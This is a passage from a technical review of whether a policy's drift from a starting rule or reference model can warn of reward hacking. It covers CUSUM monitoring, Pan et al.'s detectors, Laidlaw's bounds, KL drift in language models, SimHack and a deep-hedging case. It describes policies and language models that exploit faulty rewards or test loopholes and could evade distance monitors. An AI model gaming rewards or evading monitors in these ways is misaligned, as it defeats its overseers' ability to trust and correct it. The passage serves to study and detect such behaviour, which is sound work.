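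Both studies could generate examples freely by slightly altering recorded ones. Altering a policy's recorded states may produce states it never reaches, and running the policy for longer produces correlated states. Neither study involved control policies, but CART would face the same near-ties with them.

Different tree diagrams can describe the same decisions. For example, "Heat if the room is cold and electricity is cheap" can be drawn with either test first. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, collected the trees that came close to the best possible score at predicting whether released prisoners would be rearrested. On average they found about 12,785 trees, of which only about 2,135 differed in their predictions. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) also notes that these collections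 may contain many trees that give identical predictions on the test data.

McTavish and colleagues solve this by rewriting each tree in a standard form, as a minimal list of conditions joined by "or". Two trees then have the same form exactly when they make the same decisions. The method is for yes-or-no outputs and inputs already divided into yes-or-no tests, so thresholds have to be fixed in advance.

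Scores based on structure can mislead as much as the diagrams do. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Model Interpretability in Bayesian Framework*, Afrabandpey, Peltola and colleagues (2019) compared surrogate trees from resampled data node by node, checking whether each pair of nodes tested the same input at a similar threshold. On a scale where 1 means nothing in common, average dissimilarity ranged from 0.62 to 0.83 across six data sets. But the two ways of drawing the same heating rule would score 1, because neither node tests the same input in both trees.

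The number of leaves is no more reliable. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, fitted trees with linear formulas in their leaves over 100 simulated runs. With one method, the trees had between 8 and 17 leaves, although they consistently reproduced about 99% of the variation in the original model's predictions. Someone using the number of leaves to track complexity could therefore have seen it double when the model had not become more complex.

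A similar structure does not guarantee similar behaviour either. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways of summarising a forest. In two of its simulations, the method that best reproduced the forest's use of inputs was the worst at reproducing its predictions. Conversely, *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) found policy networks that behaved identically in a task but whose inputs ranked differently in importance.

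A better way to compare two checkpoints' trees is to run both on the same fixed set of states and count how often their actions differ. Herbinger and colleagues also compare how trees divide up the states, using the Rand index, which is the share of pairs of states that both trees put in the same leaf or both put in different leaves. If reviewers need a diagram, *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) suggests reporting how reliably the procedure picks each input for a test and how much the threshold varies once it has picked that input.

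### Testing a series of checkpoints

Monitoring involves many comparisons, each of which can raise a false alarm. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Lowering the rate to 0.25% per test reduces that chance to about 5%, but a slow decline may then go unnoticed because no single score is low enough to trigger an alarm.

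A *cumulative-sum test*, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small shortfalls instead. After each checkpoint, the running sum is

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + (baseline − score_t) − k)

and the alarm sounds when S_t exceeds a limit h. The allowance k stops ordinary fluctuations from building up, and the sum never drops below zero, so good early scores cannot hide a later decline. A common choice is to set k at half a standard deviation of the score and h at four or five.

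Suppose the baseline is 97.9% and each score is the average of six refits. If a single fit has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. Then k is 0.25 points and h is four standard deviations, or 2 points.

| Checkpoint | Fidelity | Points below baseline | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1% | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 97.6% | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 98.0% | −0.1 | 0 |
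| 4 | 97.2% | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 97.3% | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 97.0% | 0.9 | 1.45 |
| 7 | 97.2% | 0.7 | 1.90 |
| 8 | 97.1% | 0.8 | 2.45 |

The alarm sounds at checkpoint 8, although no score is more than 0.9 points below the baseline. Testing each checkpoint separately at the 0.25% level would raise an alarm only for a fall of at least 1.4 points. The sum was last at zero at checkpoint 3, which suggests the decline began just after that.

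With these settings, if errors are independent and bell-shaped, a false alarm occurs on average about once every 340 checkpoints. A lasting fall of half a point takes about eight checkpoints to detect, and one of a full point takes about three. A real fall in fidelity may still be harmless, so these figures do not measure the share of alarms that lead to a failure.

The test is very sensitive to errors in the baseline. If the baseline also came from only six refits, it could easily be half a point too high. Every later score would then look half a point too low, and the alarm would typically sound within about eight checkpoints even if the policy had not changed. The baseline therefore needs far more refits than each later checkpoint.

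Errors that persist from one checkpoint to the next also make false alarms more common, so each refit should use a new seed and a fresh sample of training episodes. The limit h can also be set by experiment. One refits the surrogate to the step-zero checkpoint several hundred times, arranges the scores into artificial series of 20 checkpoints, and sets h so that only 5% of the series exceed it. Because the policy is the same throughout, every alarm in these series is false. This calibration does not account for changes in the states the policy visits, so it applies only to scores on the fixed set.

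## Whether distance from the start predicts reward hacking

A direct test would measure how closely a policy agrees with its starting rule throughout many training runs, and check whether agreement fell earlier or further in the runs that ended in reward hacking. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Marton and colleagues found the fault in their grid-world policy by reading its finished tree, and Kadkol and Wong recorded a collapse in returns but did not measure agreement with the rule. The available evidence is indirect and comes from comparisons between finished policies, penalties that keep a policy near its start, and language models, which do not start as readable rules.

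### Flagging bad policies by comparison with a trusted one

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was the first systematic study of when reward hacking occurs. The researchers wrote nine proxy rewards for simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment, and for the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, others replaced a goal with a different measure of it, and one measured the right quantity in too small an area.

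| Task | Fault in the proxy reward | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalised too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes penalised too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Health penalised too little | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
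| Riverraid | Smooth movement given too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

The networks trained on each proxy varied in size, with the largest having 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward. In five of the nine cases they earned less true reward, and in four of those five, true reward dropped suddenly at a certain size.

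The clearest example is a car that has to join a busy highway from a ramp. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks merged the car, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp so that the highway traffic never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised commuting time because the car on the ramp never merged.

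Checking that the proxy and true rewards agree would not have prevented this kind of failure in general. In most cases Pan and colleagues examined, the two rewards had a strong positive correlation, even in the states the hacking policies visited.

They then asked whether a detector could pick out the bad policies without seeing the true reward. The detector receives a *trusted policy*, a small or medium-sized network that people have confirmed performs acceptably. One of the researchers labelled the other policies acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards, and left out the ambiguous ones.

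All of the detectors measure distance from the trusted policy. They run the unknown policy for 5 episodes in traffic or 32 in the pandemic. At every tenth step in traffic, and at every step in the pandemic, they compare the probabilities that the two policies give to each action in the current state. The detectors differ in how they turn these comparisons into one score:

- **Mean Jensen-Shannon** averages the Jensen-Shannon divergence over the steps.
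- **Mean Hellinger** averages the Hellinger distance, which is half the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities.
- **Range Hellinger** takes the largest Hellinger distance minus the smallest.

Each percentage in the table is the chance that a random problematic policy gets a higher score than a random acceptable one, so guessing would give 50%. The figures in brackets are F-1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of problematic policies caught. They use the alarm threshold that worked best in hindsight. The last column gives the F-1 score for flagging every policy, calculated from the number of problematic ones.

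| Task | Problematic | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% (0.824) | 81.0% (0.824) | 76.2% (0.824) | (0.824) |
| Merge, too small an area | 9 of 16 | 74.6% (0.818) | 74.6% (0.818) | 57.1% (0.720) | (0.720) |
| Merge, speed for commuting time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% (0.583) | 55.4% (0.646) | 71.4% (0.842) | (0.467) |
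| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% (0.900) | 88.9% (0.900) | 74.1% (0.857) | (0.857) |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 6 of 13 | 45.2% (0.706) | 59.5% (0.750) | 88.1% (0.923) | (0.632) |

No detector worked on every task, since each scored below 60% on at least one. The two averages did little better than guessing on the task where cars block the ramp. Five of the 15 F-1 scores look better than they are, because flagging everything would give the same score.

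The samples are also small, with 6 problematic and 7 acceptable policies, so guessing would score 50% with a standard error of about 17 points. Only one of the 15 percentages, the 88.1% for the pandemic task, is more than two standard errors above guessing. But averaged over the five tasks, the detectors score 68%, 72% and 73%, which is two to three standard errors above guessing if the tasks are independent. Distance from a trusted policy therefore probably carries some information about which policies are bad.

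It is harder to say how much of that information comes from behaviour. The trusted policies were fairly small networks, and hacking was more common in large ones, so network size alone might have separated many of these policies. A fair test would include size as a baseline.

In the pandemic task, the range did far better than either average. The larger networks tightened restrictions before infections had visibly risen. If a policy differs from the trusted one mainly at a few such moments, an average over 200 steps will dilute the difference, while the range will still show it. This result comes from only one task.

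Unlike drift monitoring, the test by Pan and colleagues compared separate networks at the end of training rather than checkpoints of one network. Its trusted policy was also a network rather than a rule that anyone could read.

### Sudden changes leave little time for a warning

Pan and colleagues call the sudden losses *phase transitions*. Tests of several networks below the critical size would have shown no problem, and extrapolating from them to larger networks would have given a wrong forecast.

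If a policy can change just as suddenly during training, a drift measure may detect the change only after it has happened. If engineers save a checkpoint every 10,000 steps and the policy switches from merging to blocking the ramp within 2,000, it can look normal at one checkpoint and already be hacking the reward by the next. Saving checkpoints more often would shorten the delay before anyone notices, but the measure can give a warning only if the policy moves away from the rule before the true reward falls.

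In the study's one experiment on training time, a Riverraid proxy put too little weight on smooth movement. The true reward rose along with the proxy at first and fell only with further training. (The "no" for this proxy in the first table refers to larger networks.) The policy was presumably moving away from its starting point in both phases, so a distance that kept growing would not have shown when the true reward began to fall.

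### Reward hacking defined against a base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a starting point, the *base policy*, such as a model of how people drive. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The correlation requirement excludes proxies that were never sensible, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. A mediocre result that still improves on the base policy does not count as hacking.

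From this definition they derive a lower bound on the true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Each gain is the policy's improvement over the base policy in average reward per step, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Here r is the correlation, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures.

Suppose r is 0.8, so √(1 − r²) is 0.6, and the proxy gain is 2. If χ² is 4, the true gain is at least (2 − 0.6 × 2)/0.8 = 1. If χ² is 25, the bound is (2 − 0.6 × 5)/0.8 = −1.25, and the policy may or may not be hacking. The robot at the fork had a χ² of 89 when the smoothed rule had a 1% chance of turning right, so its proxy gain would have to exceed 5.7 for the bound to rule out hacking.

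In principle, a monitor could calculate this bound at every checkpoint. It would need an estimate of r, which requires measuring the true reward on a sample of the base policy's behaviour but not on the new policy's. As long as the bound stays above zero, the policy is not hacking. Once the bound falls below zero, it no longer rules out hacking, but it does not show that the policy is hacking either.

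Distances between actions give no such guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this for a broad family of action penalties, including KL divergence, by constructing an environment in which a policy can permanently leave a good state. The base policy has a 1% chance of leaving at each step, and a second policy has a 2% chance. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a start in the good state, the discounted share of time spent there drops from about 50% to about 34%. This one-point difference in action probabilities is enough to lower the true reward substantially while the proxy reward rises.

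The experiments closely resemble the case of a policy that starts as a readable rule. In the traffic task, the base policy is a network trained to copy the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula in which a driver goes as fast as possible but brakes when too close to the car ahead. In the insulin task, the network copies a PID controller. The pandemic network copies a mixture of hand-written strategies and strategies that governments actually used, so it doesn't correspond to a single rule. In all three tasks, training started from the base policy.

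The other two base policies are not simple rules. One was trained on the true reward in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes, then made to act at random 10% of the time. The proxy in that task also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears to be watered. The other base policy is a fine-tuned language model.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on the proxy with no penalty, with a penalty on the distance between actions, and with a penalty on the distance between occupancy measures. The table gives the median true reward over five runs for the best version of each penalty.

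| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Action penalty | Occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as action penalty | Not run |

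Without a penalty, training led to hacking in all five tasks. Penalising actions prevented the worst results, but in the pandemic and insulin tasks it left the policy about where it started. Penalising occupancy did better in all four tasks where the two penalties differ. These results are best cases, because the researchers chose each penalty's strength using the true reward, which designers usually can't see.

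Results at other penalty strengths show that hacking can set in abruptly. In traffic, raising the strength of the KL action penalty by a factor of 2.5 improved the median true reward from −45.7 thousand to −1.3 thousand. The insulin task needed a 25-fold increase for a similar recovery, from −590 thousand to −84 thousand, and improved steadily in between. Pan and colleagues also found sudden losses in traffic and a gradual one with insulin, although their insulin task treated cost as the true reward and health risk as the proxy. A drift measure might therefore give more warning in some tasks than in others, but comparing penalty strengths or network sizes is not the same as watching a policy over time.

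These runs have most of what a direct test would need. A network starts as a copy of the driving model or the PID controller, training turns it into a policy that hacks its reward, and the simulator provides the true reward. Someone could save checkpoints during training, measure rule agreement and same-size fidelity at each, and see whether either falls before the true reward does.

### Preventing hacking and detecting it

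Penalising distance can prevent hacking even if a large distance is not a reliable sign of it. The experiments suggest that the hacking policies were far from the base policy and that some useful policies were near it. Using distance as a detector also requires good policies to be rare at large distances, which the experiments do not establish.

The pandemic task gives some reason to doubt that good policies are close to the base policy. The policy trained on the true reward gained 9.6 points over the base policy, while the best penalised policy gained 2.0. This gap may have arisen only because the proxy failed to lead training towards the better policies. But if those policies are far from the base policy, a distance alarm would flag them as well as the hack. In the traffic and insulin tasks, the penalised policies achieved about 85% of the possible gain at distances the penalty allowed.

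Using a distance as a penalty also makes it less useful as a warning. Training then favours whatever raises the proxy without raising the measured distance, including hacks that the measure barely registers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes this point about any metric that feeds back into training. Pan and colleagues warn that a detector used this way must hold up against a policy that is learning to evade it.

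There is a more basic limit. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study language models whose answers an automatic checker either accepts or rejects. They assume that the checker accepts every correct answer but may accept some wrong ones too. Their argument compares two possibilities:

1. Every accepted answer is correct, so there is no hacking.
2. Some accepted answers are wrong, and the model is learning to produce them.

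The checker gives the same rewards in both cases, so training proceeds in the same way and leaves the same kinds of records. A monitor that uses only those records must therefore raise an alarm equally often in both. If it detects hacking 90% of the time when hacking occurs, it also raises a false alarm 90% of the time in the case without hacking. This holds even if the monitor has access to all of the parameters and action probabilities, which are enough to calculate the model's distance from the start.

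The proof concerns the worst case, and real monitors can use other knowledge. Pan and colleagues' detectors did better than guessing partly because people had already checked the trusted policy. A checked starting rule helps in the same way, but it does not show whether a departure from it is an improvement or a hack. Moya and colleagues show that audits can supply this information, with someone checking whether a sample of accepted answers is correct.

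People can also use the reference policy directly, without calculating a distance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that starts with a proxy reward and a reference policy, which might be built from rules of thumb. The method shows a judge one episode from the trained policy and one from the reference policy, asks which is better, and corrects the proxy where it rated the worse episode too highly. It then retrains the policy and repeats the comparison. On Pan and colleagues' tasks, with simulated judges, this needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The reference policy does not have to be good, because the judge decides whether each departure from it is an improvement.

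### Language models and the distance from a reference model

Most recent research on reward hacking concerns language models. The starting point in these studies is a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning, and drift is usually measured by the KL divergence from it. The reference model is not a rule that people can read, so these studies provide evidence about distance from a starting point in general rather than fidelity to a simple rule.

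*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that KL divergence does not measure the direction of a change. It adds up differences in the probabilities of individual tokens (word fragments), regardless of what they mean. Suppose the reference model opens 5% of its replies by flattering the user, and the trained model always does so but is otherwise the same. The KL divergence for a whole reply is then ln(1/0.05), or 3.0. A harmless change in style that adds 0.02 per token would come to 10 over a 500-token reply, more than three times as much.

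The survey adds that models often over-optimise a faulty reward even under strict limits on KL. Laidlaw and colleagues saw this in their language-model task, where they used another model to judge whether trained models gave better replies than the reference model. With the best-performing KL penalty, the median trained model won 51.5% of comparisons, but one of the five runs had hacked its reward and won only 11.9%. With a chi-squared penalty, all five runs won between 52% and 54%.

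KL divergence is a better guide to *forgetting*, the loss of earlier abilities when a model learns something new, than to reward hacking. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) first taught a small network to recognise digits and items of clothing, then trained it further only to tell odd digits from even ones. The KL divergence from the original network, measured on the new task alone, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. In language models the figure was 71%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52, or about 27% of the variation, and noted that a larger KL divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

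This contrast makes sense. Forgetting is by definition the loss of something the original model could do. For a policy that starts from a rule, the equivalent is losing something the rule got right, and distance may well help to predict that. Reward hacking is a change that raises the training reward, as real improvements also do.

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked at the direction of change instead of its size. They trained a model with three billion parameters on maths problems that contained a loophole. For each weight matrix, they extracted the strongest single direction of the total change since the start. In a run without hacking, the directions at steps 20 and 80 had an average similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. In a hacking run, the average was roughly 0.2 lower,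 and in some layers the similarity was below 0.1.

This is not yet an early warning. In ordinary training on this task, the proxy reward levelled off near its maximum within about 50 steps, so by step 80 the model had been hacking for some time. The result is also preliminary and comes from a single model. When Deng and colleagues confined training to directions learned from a short period of clean examples, the true reward after two passes through the data was between 0.51 and 0.53, compared with zero for ordinary training. Like the results from Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties, this shows that restricting movement can prevent hacking, which is different from recognising it.

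An overall average can also miss a change confined to one kind of situation. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes models that call external tools, such as a search engine, and then continue from the results. The analysis tracked the 95th percentile, rather than the mean, of how far individual token probabilities had moved from the reference model. During training, this figure grew steadily after tool calls but stayed level or fell in ordinary text. Meanwhile, the overall KL divergence, the reward and the training loss all remained stable.

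The overall average can barely change even when divergence rises sharply in one context. Suppose 5% of tokens follow a tool call, and the average KL divergence per token is 0.020 everywhere. If it rises to 0.100 after tool calls and falls to 0.016 elsewhere, the overall average is 0.0202, almost the same as before. Microsoft's experiments were small and concerned unstable training rather than reward hacking, but measuring each context separately also works for a policy that starts from a rule. For a thermostat, rule agreement can be reported separately for freezing nights, mild days and the hours when electricity is expensive.

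The most successful forecasts of reward hacking do not use distance from the start. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained language models on programming problems with a loophole, such as letting the model write the tests its own code had to pass. They define the *onset* of hacking as the first training step where at least half of the model's attempts exploit the loophole. Across 325 runs, the onset depended heavily on the order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem and the learning rate, even when the starting model was the same. A model that hacked more often at the start did not necessarily reach the onset sooner.

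The simulator SimHack keeps three probabilities for each problem: that the model solves it, that it hacks, and that it does something else. At each step it draws a batch of attempts from these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities for all problems according to which attempts earned a reward. The researchers fitted the size of these adjustments to ten real runs of a small model. They then used the simulator to predict the median onset of hacking for a model about seven times larger, under eight training set-ups not used in the fitting. The typical error was 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of each set-up had an error of 23.5%, because the onset varies so much from run to run.

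The researchers also used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the problems. In real training, reward hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orderings than with four standard ones. Starting with the easy problems, a common practice, led to earlier reward hacking than many of the alternatives.

SimHack works because the researchers already had a reliable way to recognise the hack, whereas a general measure of drift is meant to work without one. It also suggests why distance could be slow to reveal hacking. Suppose the share of attempts that hack rises from 0.1% to 1%. That is a tenfold increase in hacking, but it adds at most 0.9 percentage points to the total variation distance between the model and its starting point. Ordinary learning could easily change the model's answers by more than that over the same period.

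Comparing the first and last checkpoints will usually reveal hacking once it is common. But *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this comparison can confuse when a shortcut became obvious with when it first emerged. An AI agent in that study dated the onset by sampling checkpoints across the whole run, identifying a suspicious habit, and narrowing the gap between a checkpoint before it appeared and one after. This worked in three cases, mostly where the shortcut left visible traces in the text, such as a recurring phrase or template. To find out whether drift comes before hacking, researchers will need to date both in this way.

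## A worked case: a learned hedge compared with the Black-Scholes formula

In options trading, the simple rule fits on one line, and policies trained on real market data did worse than the rule in some years. Zernikov (2026), in *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, trained a policy for each year from 2015 to 2023, compared its decisions with the rule's, and then reduced the policy to a short formula.

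### Hedging and delta

A *call option* is the right to buy something at a fixed price, the *strike*, on a later date. The options in this study are on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares. A trader who owns a call gains when the index rises and loses when it falls. To *hedge*, the trader sells some of the index short, which earns money when the index falls. *Delta* is how much the option's price moves when the index moves by one point, so it is the natural amount to short. If delta is 0.5 and the index falls by 10 points, the option loses about 5 points and the short position gains 5.

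The two sides cancel only approximately, because delta changes as the price moves. *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities* (Black and Scholes, 1973) gives an example with a $15 stock, a $5 option and a delta of one half. If the stock jumps to $20, the option gains about $2.88 and half a share sold short loses $2.50. If the stock falls to $10, the option loses about $2.13 and the short half share gains $2.50. Traders therefore recalculate delta and adjust the short position regularly, daily in Zernikov's study.

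The formula that Black and Scholes derived for delta is

delta = N(d₁), where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)τ] / (σ√τ)

S is the price of the stock or index, K the strike, r the interest rate, τ the time left in years, and σ the *volatility*, or how much the price typically varies over a year. N(d₁) is the area under the bell curve to the left of d₁, a number between 0 and 1. With the index at the strike, 60 days left, 20% volatility and an interest rate of zero, d₁ is 0.04 and delta is 0.52. Traders usually work out σ from the option's market price, and this value is called the *implied volatility*. Zernikov's version of the rule uses the latest implied volatility every day and allows for dividends.

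The formula assumes that volatility never changes. In reality, implied volatility tends to rise when a stock index falls, and higher volatility makes an option more valuable. A call therefore tends to lose less than the formula predicts, and the rule's short position is too large. Hull and White (2017), in *Optimal delta hedging for options*, point out that for this reason the usual delta does not minimise the variance of the trader's profit. To a first approximation, the hedge that does is

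delta + vega × Cov(Δσ, ΔS) / Var(ΔS)

Vega is how much the option's price rises per unit of volatility, and the ratio is how much volatility typically changes per point of the index. In the example above, with the index at 100, vega is about 16. If volatility typically rises by 0.3 percentage points when the index falls by one point, the correction is 16 × (−0.003), or about −0.05, which lowers the best hedge from 0.52 to 0.47.

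### A policy that never received the rule

Zernikov's policy takes four inputs: the ratio of the forward price (the index level adjusted for interest and dividends) to the strike, the time left, the implied volatility and its current short position. It is not given delta. Black-Scholes is therefore a reference for this policy, not its starting point, and any resemblance between the two is learned. The set-up follows *Empirical deep hedging* (Mikkilä and Kanniainen, 2023), which trained a policy directly on market data instead of simulated prices.

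Qiao and Wan (2024), in *Enhancing Black-Scholes Delta Hedging via Deep Learning*, instead used a network to learn a correction to the Black-Scholes delta. On S&P 500 options from 2010 to 2019, this hedged much better than a network that learned the whole hedge, and it needed only three years of data to match that network's performance with ten. A rule with a learned correction would also be easier to monitor than Zernikov's policy, because the correction is already separate and nobody has to subtract the rule's delta from the policy's to find it.

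The policy receives a reward of 0.3 for each day without a loss, however large the gain. On a losing day, the reward is reduced in proportion to the loss. Each episode follows one option for 21 trading days, so an episode with no losing days has a total reward of about 6.3.

The test is *walk-forward*, meaning that each policy trades only in a year later than any it learned from. For the 2022 test, for example, Zernikov trained the policy on data up to 2020, used 2021 data to choose which version to keep, and tested that version on 2022 data. The policy and the rule hedged the same options on the same days, with no trading costs. The number of test episodes grew from 75 in 2015 to 759 in 2022.

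In the table, a negative gap means that the policy shorted less than the rule. The last two columns give the natural logarithm of the ratio of the policy's variance in final profits to the rule's. Zero means equal variance, and 0.69 means that the policy's is twice as large. Downside variance counts only bad outcomes. A dagger marks a difference from the rule that is significant at the 5% level. Zernikov tested significance only for the last three columns.

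| Year | Average gap in delta | Share of decisions below the rule | Reward difference | Log variance ratio | Log downside variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | −0.036 | 86% | 1.95† | −0.18 | −0.80† |
| 2016 | −0.035 | 96% | 1.30† | −0.03 | −0.43† |
| 2017 | −0.009 | 57% | 0.41† | 0.19 | −0.16† |
| 2018 | −0.026 | 75% | 0.52 | 0.01 | −0.47 |
| 2019 | −0.027 | 76% | 1.21† | −0.19 | −0.56† |
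| 2020 | −0.052 | 82% | −0.50 | −0.01 | −0.68† |
| 2021 | −0.033 | 88% | 1.67† | 0.14 | −0.45† |
| 2022 | −0.045 | 93% | −1.91† | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| 2023 | −0.019 | 67% | 0.10 | 0.53† | −0.17† |

On average, the policies shorted less than the rule in every year, as the argument about volatility predicts. The main exceptions were options with strikes far below the index. In most years, departing from the rule raised the reward and reduced the bad outcomes.

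These gaps are averages of signed differences, so decisions above the rule cancel decisions below it. This matters most in 2017, when the policy was below the rule in only 57% of decisions, so the average gap of 0.009 probably understates how far apart the two were. An average of absolute differences would measure the distance better, but Zernikov does not report one.

### Why reward fell in 2022

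The S&P 500 fell 19.9% during 2022. A short position is most useful on days when the index and the call both lose value. Such days made up 54.7% of the total, more than in any other test year. On those days, the policy's short position recovered 92% of the call's average loss, while the rule's recovered 101%.

The policy's smaller hedge relies on rising volatility to offset some of the call's loss when the index falls. In 2022, rising volatility offset only 7.9% of that loss. On days when both the index and the call fell, the policy earned 5.47 less reward per episode than the rule. It earned 3.56 more than the rule on all other days, for a net shortfall of about 1.9 per episode.

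### Why variance rose in 2023

In 2023 the volatility effect almost disappeared. The correlation between changes in the index and changes in implied volatility was only −0.08, and movements in the index alone explained 86% of the changes in option prices. The Black-Scholes hedge works very well under these conditions. The variance of its final profit is

option variance + hedge variance + 2 × covariance = 5.713 + 5.254 − 10.918 = 0.049

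The two sides cancelled almost completely. The policy still shorted less than the rule, so it kept more of the gain when the index rose. Those extra gains count as variance, and the policy's variance was 69% higher than the rule's, at about 0.083 compared with 0.049. The difference was small in absolute terms, given that the rule's variance had been 1.735 in 2020.

Neither year is a clear case of reward hacking. In 2022 the policy did badly on the reward it was trained for, because the market differed from the one it had learned in. In 2023 its reward was about the same as the rule's, but something the reward didn't measure got worse. A trader who wanted steady profits would say the reward was badly chosen, but one who cared only about losses would see no failure, because downside variance fell.

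### Testing the gap as a warning signal

Zernikov does not test whether a larger gap from the rule goes with worse results, but the published tables allow a rough check. The rank correlations below are calculated from those tables and do not appear in the paper. They compare the order of the years on two measures and range from −1 to 1. The gap is measured by its absolute value.

| Compared across the nine years | Rank correlation |
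|---|---|
| Size of gap and reward difference | −0.08 |
| Size of gap and log variance ratio | −0.58 |
| Size of gap and log downside variance ratio | −0.35 |
| Variance of the option's own profit and reward difference | −0.63 |

The two years with the largest gaps, 2020 and 2022, are also the only two in which the policy earned less reward than the rule. The gap may therefore carry some information about reward, although the first figure alone suggests that it carries none. If the years were shuffled at random, this match would have a 1 in 36 chance, because nine years contain 36 possible pairs.

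The match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it was noticed only after looking at the figures, and other patterns might have seemed just as striking. Only the 2022 loss was statistically significant. Zernikov repeated the training twice with different random seeds. The 2022 loss appeared both times, but the 2020 loss shrank to 0.03 in one repeat, and in the other the policy also lost reward in 2023, a year with a small gap in the main run.

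A simpler signal, the variance of the option's own profit, would have picked out the same two years, since it was highest in 2020 and 2022. This variance depends on the market and not on the hedge, and it tracks the reward difference much more closely than the gap does. The gap may only reflect a turbulent market, because the policy's correction tends to grow when implied volatility is high. The gap could then widen even if the policy had not changed, so drift also has to be measured on a fixed set of states.

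In the other seven years, the rank correlation between gap and reward difference is +0.93, so larger departures from the rule went with larger gains. This suggests why the overall correlation is near zero. Shorting less than the rule is in effect a bet on how volatility will behave, and a larger gap is a larger bet, which increases both the possible gain and the possible loss.

For ordinary variance, years with larger gaps tended to have better results. An alarm set off by large gaps would have missed the two worst years, 2017 and 2023, which had the two smallest gaps. The rule's own variance was also lowest in those years, so even modest extra variance produced a high ratio. About one random shuffle in ten would give a correlation at least as strong as −0.58 in either direction.

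All of these figures are based on only nine points, which are not fully independent because the policies for neighbouring years learned from much of the same data.

### Turning each policy into a formula

Zernikov then used symbolic regression to find a short formula for each policy. The search kept Black-Scholes fixed and looked only for a correction g:

formula's delta = Black-Scholes delta + g(m, τ, σ)

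Here m is the ratio of the forward price to the strike, and the formula limits the result to between 0 and 1. The formula does not use the policy's current position, which the network could see. Zernikov fitted some formulas to the policy and others to a smoothed version of it. The procedure chose the shortest formula whose error on the validation year was within 10% of the lowest.

For 2016 it chose

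g = σ(eᵐ − 2.949)

The correction is negative until the forward price is about 8% above the strike, and it grows in proportion to volatility. The table applies it to the earlier example, with 60 days left, 20% volatility and an interest rate of zero.

| Forward price ÷ strike | Black-Scholes delta | Correction | Formula's delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1.0 | 0.52 | −0.05 | 0.47 |
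| 1.1 | 0.89 | +0.01 | 0.90 |

The formulas for 2017 and 2019, m − 1.045 and m − 1.063, are simpler still. A reviewer can see from them roughly what the policies do, and that they do it for much the same reason as the textbook correction. The policies correct in the same direction as the textbook, but the hedges differ because the policies learned to avoid daily losses rather than to minimise variance.

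On the test years, the formulas' deltas differed from the policies' by 0.021 on average, with an average correlation of 0.995. Most of the variation in both comes from the Black-Scholes part, so the high correlation is less impressive than it looks. A fairer comparison is with the plain rule without a correction, whose average error must be at least as large as the average gap.

| Year | Length of correction | Formula's average error | Plain rule's average error |
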